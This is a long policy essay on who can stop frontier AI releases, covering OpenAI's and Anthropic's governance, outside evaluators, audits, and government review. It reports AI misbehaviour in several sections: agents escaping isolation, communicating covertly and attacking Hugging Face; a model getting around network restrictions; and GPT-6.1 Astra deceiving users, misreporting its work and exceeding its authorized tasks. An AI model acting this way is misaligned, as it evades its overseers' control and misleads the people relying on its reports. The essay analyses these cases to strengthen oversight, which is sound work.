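The committee reports to a board that largely overlaps with the company's. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The nonprofit's board can remove the company's directors, but most of its members would be deciding whether to remove themselves. The company's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. A director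 who kept blocking profitable launches could therefore lose their seat on the company's board.

Directors who sit on two boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It may remind directors which duty applies, but it probably does little about biases they haven't noticed.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of OpenAI's ten directors as having commercial ties to the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, and their banks are also OpenAI customers.

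Being a customer is a weaker interest than owning shares, and other ties create a clearer interest in growth. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also describes a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares. D'Angelo and Altman were both on the safety committee when Kolter joined it in August 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement at the time. Altman left the committee the following month.

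The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, but it lets the board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily meets the requirement if only employment disqualifies a director. It might not meet it if ties to major customers also count.

Even a director with no outside interests serves a nonprofit whose stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. If a delayed release lowered the company's value by 1%, the stake would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum that the nonprofit planned in March to spend over the following year. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern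 that this could bias the committee towards speed. The money would go to charity, not to the directors, but that may strengthen the temptation for a director who hopes to spend it on curing diseases.

### Part-time directors and a fast-moving incident

The committee's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which is strange because the nonprofit's committee must approve the company's safety decisions. Without its own staff, the committee has to rely largely on tests and explanations from the people whose work it reviews.

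The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much can happen before such a committee has anything to vote on. OpenAI was training and testing models that were supposed to have no access to the internet. Around 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The following dates come from the account by Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's own reports:

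- On 12 May, agents began using an improvised message board. Staff noticed it that month but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.
- Around 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, carrying out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend. OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

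OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests on 27 June or left them off after 4 July. They misjudged the danger, and the monitors meant to read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. It is not public whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the warning signs. The committee's powers cover model development as well as deployment, so it arguably had a right to know. But a power to halt releases would not have helped, because no release was imminent.

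OpenAI afterwards paused certain training for two weeks to improve security, and held back one large training run until 28 August. It had also slowed down Astra, a new model, on its own initiative. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability, so its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards before development continued at full speed.

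Another model got around its network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's account, says that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would have greatly shortened the delay in September but made no difference in June, when nobody thought stopping was necessary.

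The safety committee gained some expertise on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and he joined the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI follow human intentions until 2021, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He can attend the company's board meetings but has no vote there. His appointment met the condition for a second director without a seat on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. He kept his government post but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with evaluations.

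OpenAI is unlikely to have expected Christiano to be reassuring about AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is difficult while the committee's decisions remain confidential.

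A public report could help. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish one on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain called for the report to disclose when the committee had delayed or halted a release, what staff the committee had, and what the company had told it before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could publish most of this without helping an attacker or a competitor.

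### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of a developer withholding a finished model. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

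Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the fullest explanation. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and persisting through obstacles.

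Who made the decision is not public. Jain explained it, but press accounts attribute it only to "the company". Management may have accepted a Safety Advisory Group recommendation against the release, or it may have withdrawn the model because it expected Kolter's committee to refuse approval. The committee may also have actually refused. A decision by managers alone would show that they were willing to give up a launch. If the committee forced the decision, that would be the best evidence yet that the nonprofit can overrule the business.

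The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, but not for deception or overstepping a task. So someone seems to have used the kind of discretion that the memorandum gives the committee. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's commercial interest conflicted with safety less here than it might seem. Customers don't want an assistant that ignores their instructions and then misreports its work, and OpenAI still had a strong model to sell because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. A model that served its customers perfectly but endangered third parties would be a harder test of that discretion.

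### Anthropic's founders and its trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but an ordinary release doesn't need either body's approval.

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 as a group of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would eventually choose most of its board. Its share-sale prospectus, published in October 2026, explains how this arrangement works alongside the founders' control. The descriptions of share classes below come from the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* and commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

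| Share class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors, with no vote on most other matters |
| F (a single share) | The seven founders jointly | Always 50.1% on ordinary matters |
| E | Employees, largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters only |

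The trust's shares carry no right to the company's profits, so the trust itself gains nothing from a higher share price. In this respect it is more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit. A trustee could still have a conflict of interest. One who runs a charity, for example, might hope for donations from Anthropic's employees, who have pledged a lot of their shares to good causes.

The trust's power to stop a release is indirect. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who agreed. The board would then have to tell the chief executive to hold the model back, or appoint a new chief executive who would. This might take weeks, and the company could launch the model in the meantime.

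Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees vote with them. When Anthropic announced the trust, it described a similar safeguard that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had a sensible reason for it, since trustees can make serious mistakes and nobody elects them. But most founders and employees own shares in the company, so people with a financial stake can overrule people without one, even during a dispute about whether to release a model.

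Public shareholders will have no such power. Even if they all voted together, the founders would outvote them 50.1% to 49.9%. This protects the founders from investors who want a faster launch, which could make it easier to delay a dangerous model, but it equally protects founders who want to launch too soon. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. Mowshowitz expects the trust to have much more influence once enough founders have left, although he thinks it still looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

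The *Los Angeles Times* says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees believed the founders were no longer devoted to safety. In such a dispute, the founders would be under considerable financial pressure because Anthropic has commitments of roughly $500 billion for chips and data centres, according to the newspaper. Investors expected the company's shares to start trading in November 2026, but it had not listed them by 18 November.

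### Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have published less about who can stop a release, and under their published policies the decision stays inside the company. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an "appropriate corporate governance body" decides whether the safety case for a dangerous capability is good enough. Google has named councils of its own senior staff to do such reviews. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the judgement to senior decision-makers, who answer to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and controlling shareholder. xAI, now part of SpaceX, said in its 2025 framework that it intended to name "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, but Elon Musk controls the company they work for.

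None of these frameworks gives anyone outside management a veto over releases. If Zuckerberg or Musk wants to release a model, his company's framework names nobody who can refuse. Senior staff at these companies may well be careful, and Google executives have a reason to be, since a disaster would damage the reputation of the company's many other products.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

The power to stop a release is weaker if the people it restrains can change the rules. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever other developers did, and the pledge helped give the company its reputation for caution. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose such changes, and the board could approve them after consulting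 the trust. The same two officials decide whether a model meets the policy, so they could propose relaxing a rule that they would otherwise have to enforce.

Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company took a similar position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that Anthropic will give outside evaluators access but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI.

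This argument has some merit. If Anthropic had stopped alone in February, OpenAI and Google would probably have carried on, and a promise to stop that a company can't keep may be worse than an honest statement that it won't stop. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The old commitment was also most valuable when stopping would be expensive and rivals would not wait, which is the situation Anthropic now gives as a reason to drop it.

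On 18 November 2026, shortly before the planned share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the removal of the pause commitments. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some of the signatories want AI development to go faster, so a signature doesn't necessarily mean support for a pause. The statement shows that a company can face public criticism for withdrawing a commitment, but not that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, most of which never made such a strong one.

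OpenAI has also loosened its release rules. It once said it would release only models with a risk of "medium" or below. It changed that policy in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the update, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

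In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the framework that developer has published. Not For Private Gain found the new framework weaker in several ways than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
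|---|---|---|
| Model with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

If this comparison is right, OpenAI's strictest promises are the ones it can most easily break without a fine. OpenAI might reply that companies will promise less if regulators can punish them over every ambitious promise, and that the voluntary framework still guides its staff. The point about incentives is fair, but the reply gives people outside the company little to rely on.

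The Preparedness Framework also didn't specify safeguards for models with critical capabilities. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra came close before it had done so. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to revise the framework in August 2026 and added monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power. The new safeguards may be better than anything OpenAI would have written in 2025, because it now knows much more about what can go wrong. But it had to write them while waiting to release the model they would apply to, and a strict rule would have delayed that release.

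OpenAI can't rewrite its agreement with California in the same way, because ending the agreement requires the attorney general's written consent. If the company took away the committee's power to halt a release, the attorney general could take the dispute to court in San Francisco. For other material changes to the committee's authority, the nonprofit only has to give advance notice.

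## Independence of outside evaluators and auditors

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A regulator can act only on incidents it knows about, and the company usually learns of them first. Outsiders with access to a developer's models and records can narrow the gap between what the company knows and what the regulator knows. Evaluators test models and safeguards, while auditors check whether a company has done what it said it would, although people often use the terms loosely.

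How far the public can rely on these outsiders depends on five things:

1. Who pays them. An evaluator that lives on a developer's fees can lose them by writing an unwelcome report.
2. Who appoints and dismisses them. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one.
3. What they may see. Good test results may look less impressive to someone who also knows how the company trained the model.
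4. What they may publish. A warning that only the company reads puts little pressure on the company.
5. Whether they can stop anything. Without that power, an evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous and watch the release go ahead.

Early evaluations did badly on several of these tests. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) evaluated GPT-4 and an early Claude model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes this work as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and warns against calling it auditing. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in the report.

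### METR's team at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an Anthropic employee. A month later, six METR staff had desks, company laptops and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will generally try to share even these when there is a strong enough reason.

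METR nearly passes the test on payment. It relies on donations and accepts no fee for its assessments, though it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive financially if Anthropic ended the arrangement, but the access would be harder to replace.

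Anthropic controls METR's access because it chose METR as an evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, thinks evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which quotes her, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions.

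Under the final terms, METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Newer partners get less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

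In a separate project between August and October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It concluded in November that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That finding was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares, so METR evidently had real freedom to reach its own conclusions.

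Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the risks. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced the redactions. A second evaluator with the same access as METR could check the redactions without publishing the sensitive details.

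Six people can also review only a limited amount of material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says they will receive as many documents as an employee does while trying to design their own tests, and that some material will go unreviewed. Krell sells security services himself, but his point about the workload is hard to dispute.

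Anthropic sets four criteria for outside evaluators: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. None of them gives an evaluator power over a release. If METR decided a new model was too dangerous, it could publish that opinion, and Anthropic's management could release the model anyway. Criticism can still improve the company's written case. In May, after reviewing a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it expected the company to revise the public version.

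### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise in September by pledging "employee-like access" for independent evaluators at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, but the terms fall well short of that pledge. Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with access tied to agreed claims |
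| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

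Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that someone switched off a monitor for a week, for example, and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company influence over the evidence that people are least likely to write down.

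OpenAI decides in advance which employees may talk to Apollo's assessors. If any other employee approaches them, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also cannot read Slack, which employees use to message one another. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired fear that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

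OpenAI cannot withhold information from Apollo merely because it would be unfavourable to the company. However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI can also redact evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says the company can request publication delays. A delay of several weeks may be harmless for a general report on training methods, but it could make a warning about an imminent release useless.

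Payment arrangements are less clear than at METR. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI's 2025 policy is to pay assessors in money or subsidised computing, whatever they conclude. This removes the most obvious incentive to favour OpenAI, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Goodfire has a further commercial connection, as OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information. Goodfire declined, which suggests it values its independence, but its work for OpenAI looks more like consulting than oversight.

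Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None of the four can prevent a release. The one that comes closest to a release decision is a further assessment of about eight weeks, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to run in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect releases.

### The White House Accord and the Illinois audits

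OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". It includes independent evaluation among its safety measures but does not explain how anyone should conduct it. The associated Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities asks each company to do four things, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes them:

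- put robust internal controls in place to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour
- give an internal team the power to implement them
- hire an outside auditor to assess the controls and the team's work
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and evaluate the auditor's reports

The auditor therefore examines the company's controls rather than judging whether a particular model is safe to release. OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release, but the Joint Commitment, as Cato describes it, does not require one.

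Each company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato counts this arrangement as an advantage because licensing can be slow and rigid, but companies can also use it to shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose five auditors are available, each with an independent 20% chance of approving a company's weak controls. If a regulator assigned one at random, the company would have a 20% chance of approval. If the company could sound out all five before hiring one, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one who would approve.

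The Joint Commitment does not specify what happens after a bad report. The report goes to a committee of the company's own board, which could demand changes or do very little. Cato thinks the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise, but asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the penalty for a bad one would be a fine or a ban on sales. Its main concern is that the government has too much discretion. This vagueness is also a problem for people at risk from a model, because they cannot count on the government to act.

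*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors before those standards are set.

A new Illinois law is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the law can't withdraw, as signatories of a voluntary accord can. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and at that rate a model would often be replaced before an annual audit reached it. Annual audits are therefore better suited to finding persistent problems in a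 developer's practices than to catching a dangerous release.

### A supervisor with the power to stop a release

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes replacing the embedded evaluator with a supervisor. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time to change the outcome. Someone must also answer for failing to use that ability.

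Under the proposal, the company would first name an owner for every consequential decision. Before acting, it would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it, and it would add the results later. The supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary that named the owner but not the junior employees who had objected. If something went wrong, reviewers would judge how the owner had made the decision, so an owner who had answered every warning in writing could defend a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

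Such a record would have shown who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and why. It would also have to cover earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, because these can make a release almost inevitable. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this type of decision review, so they could gain if companies adopted the idea.

The supervisor would be a team inside each developer with an employee's access. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would administer it, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. It could stop three kinds of action:

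- starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents act outside a closed test environment

The supervisor with this authority would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The list covers training and agents as well as releases, so this authority might have helped with the Hugging Face incident, but only if the supervisor had understood the early signs better than OpenAI's staff did.

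Rosenbacke and colleagues' third measure is to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. The team would define its review in advance, since nobody can say when they have fully understood a model. If a developer finished a model every 90 days and one team needed 120 days for each review, the team would fall another 30 days behind with each model.

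| Model | Ready on day | Review finished on day | Wait for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 120 | 120 days |
| B | 90 | 240 | 150 days |
| C | 180 | 360 | 180 days |
| D | 270 | 480 | 210 days |

A review team may finish with one model only after the developer has built two newer ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved questions that pass from one model to the next "review debt". They propose that each developer say in advance which reviews and incidents it must deal with before taking its next major step. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building, since a second team could clear the backlog. Review times would serve only as a warning sign, because the length of a review does not determine its quality.

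A developer could publish its decision owners and both times now, without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. Authority to stop releases would come later, first through a contract that takes effect once enough developers sign it, and eventually through law.

### What banks can and cannot teach

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Rosenbacke and colleagues identify the independent funding and enforcement powers that are missing. The state or a levy funds bank supervisors, so a bank can't cut off their money over a disagreement. Supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows the next step in advance. If necessary, they can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital.

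Bank supervision also has a voluntary precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and could suspend or expel them. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as evidence that supervision by contract can come before supervision by law. But a bank that lost its place in the clearing house also lost a service it needed, while a developer that left a supervision contract would still have its models and computers. They therefore suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with developers that have no supervisor.

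A supervisor may not use all its powers. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, expressed concern about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues also accept that bank supervision developed for slower risks within national borders. A bank cannot recognise an examination and change its behaviour the way a frontier model might. Once a model's weights are published, there may be no company in which to place a supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues' collection of 50 older institutions, from football referees to quarantine, shows how people have built checks on power, but not that similar checks would work for AI.

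### Access, accountability and capture

A completely independent evaluator would know very little. In September 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation into the Hugging Face incident that they could not have done without OpenAI's cooperation. It began as a planned two-day visit to OpenAI and grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps.

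Cooperation also influenced the report. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged considering the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. This is probably the clearest evidence of how access affects independence, and the pressure was not financial. A legal right to see transcripts would reduce that pressure, because developers could not then shut an evaluator out of the next investigation for writing a frank report.

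Expertise is harder to separate from the industry because many people who can interpret a training run have worked for a developer or may want to. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a waiting period before supervisors can work for a developer, and technical advice from outside the company. Both would help, but a long waiting period would make it harder to hire good supervisors.

Giving outsiders a veto moves a great deal of power to people who may answer to nobody. An outside supervisor would become notorious for allowing a disaster but might never hear from the patients affected by delaying a useful medicine. This would encourage excessive caution, as in the earlier example of the rare-disease model. The supervisor could also become lenient with a developer after years of working beside its staff.

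Rosenbacke and colleagues respond with a fast appeal process, rules on the evidence needed for a stop, and short emergency stops that only the independent body could extend. They also propose a review of decisions not to intervene. These safeguards are sensible, but they leave the final judgement to a group of five to seven members, including one from AI safety and one from public health or a similar field. In the proposal's outline, this body reads companies' answers and does not inspect models, but elsewhere in the proposal it decides whether a stop should continue. Making that decision would require technical staff, as well as a stronger public mandate than members of a private foundation would have.

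Pooled funding solves only part of the payment problem. No contributor to the proposed body could supply more than 20% of its money, so it would need at least five contributors. Four developers each paying the maximum would provide 80%. No single developer could defund the body by leaving, but the four might share an interest in keeping it weak. Members would have some protection from funders because they would serve fixed three-year terms and only a majority of the other members could remove them.

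Other arrangements also leave gaps in independence. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Donations avoid that dependence, but a donor may own shares in a developer. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* uses the example of the body that reviews Meta's content decisions to argue that publishing decisions at least makes capture easier to notice. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their money, but the government that set it would have influence over the supervisor.

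## Government review and restricted releases

In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use its most capable model. By the end of June, the US government was approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. Most of the change came from four decisions, none of which gave the public a formal role.

| Decision | Who made it | Published criteria | Who took part | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
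| April: Claude Mythos Preview goes only to selected organisations | Anthropic | A general aim of protecting critical software | Partners that Anthropic picked | None stated |
| 2 June: order on early government access to models | President Trump | A public order with classified thresholds | Federal agencies, with lobbying from industry | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| 12 June: export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US Commerce Department | None | Anthropic, mostly afterwards | None stated, so Anthropic negotiated |
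| 26 June: GPT-5.6 goes only to approved partners | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None | OpenAI and White House offices | None stated |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to defenders first, because it thought the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

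The case for doing this was strong. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and fixing widely used software also protects people with no connection to Anthropic.

Anthropic described suitable partners as organisations that build or maintain critical software. Thousands of organisations would fit that description, and the company didn't explain how it chose among them. Two of the launch partners, Amazon and Google, are its largest investors. A security company with access could gain customers from a rival without it. These may all have been sensible choices, since a few large companies run much of the world's software. But Anthropic didn't describe any way for those it left out, such as a hospital group or a foreign government's cybersecurity agency, to object.

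Anthropic also decided when to end the restriction. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Fable's release. He had called off signing an earlier draft, from May, because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, some people in industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows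 30.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the Federal Register printed it, sets out a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on will be covered.
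3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30-day period comes before release to the partners, so the wait for public release can be longer. Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether the process covers it. Neither the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra nor the ability to help make a biological weapon would bring a model under the process.

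The order cannot, by its own terms, be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Hyperdimensional, whose author used to work in Trump's White House and notes that he isn't speaking for OpenAI, argued that developers would still need permission in practice, which proved true within ten days.

### Nineteen days without Fable

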